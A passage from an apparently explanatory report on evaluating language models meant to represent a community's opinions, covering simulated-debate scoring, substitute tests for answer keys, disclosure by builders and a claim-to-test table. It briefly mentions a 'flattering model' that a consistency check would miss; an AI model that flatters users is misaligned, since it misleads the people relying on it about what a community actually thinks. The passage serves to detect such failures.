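Scores for the quality of reasoning have a similar weakness, because a transcript can look thoughtful even when no agent has considered another's arguments. In Jang and colleagues' simulated debates, two other models rated how well the agents justified their claims, whether they appealed to the common good, how respectful they were and how much they responded to each other. On every measure except appeals to the common good, groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as groups in which many did. On the first three measures, agents who never saw anyone else's contributions scored at least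 as well as those in real discussions.

None of the four substitutes fully replaces an answer key, but they fail in different ways. A consistency check won't detect a flattering model, but a published prediction might. A rubric can detect a model whose answers depart from the principles, even if members like those answers. When two tests give conflicting results, the builder should find out why before averaging the scores, because the model may meet one standard but not another.

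### What a builder should publish

Readers can't judge these results unless they know what the model is meant to represent. Its builder should state publicly which population the model targets, who counts as a member and how they weighted different groups. They should also give the date of the views or texts the model represents, which may be years before its release. For a descriptive model, they should say whether it represents private opinions, public statements or the comments that win votes. For a normative one, they should publish the exact text of the principles, or the procedure for reflection, that sets its standard.

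Each claim about the model then needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It reports what members think | A held-out survey, with distances for the whole community and each main group | A large distance, or groups that look too alike |
| It sounds like a member | Blind questioning by members | Judges find it more often than chance would allow |
| It predicts reactions to news | Real reactions to individual events from after its training | It does no better than a model that doesn't know the community |
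| It follows the declared principles | A rubric that includes unsettled cases | Answers that contradict the text, or firm answers where the text leaves the matter open |
| It gives members' reflective views | Predictions published before a deliberative poll | It is no closer to the result than the present survey is |

If the builder of model B had filled in the last row and found that the model failed, they could have withdrawn the claim about reflective views or gone back to training. Without the poll, they could still release the model as one that favours trials before spending, as long as they didn't claim that the members would agree.
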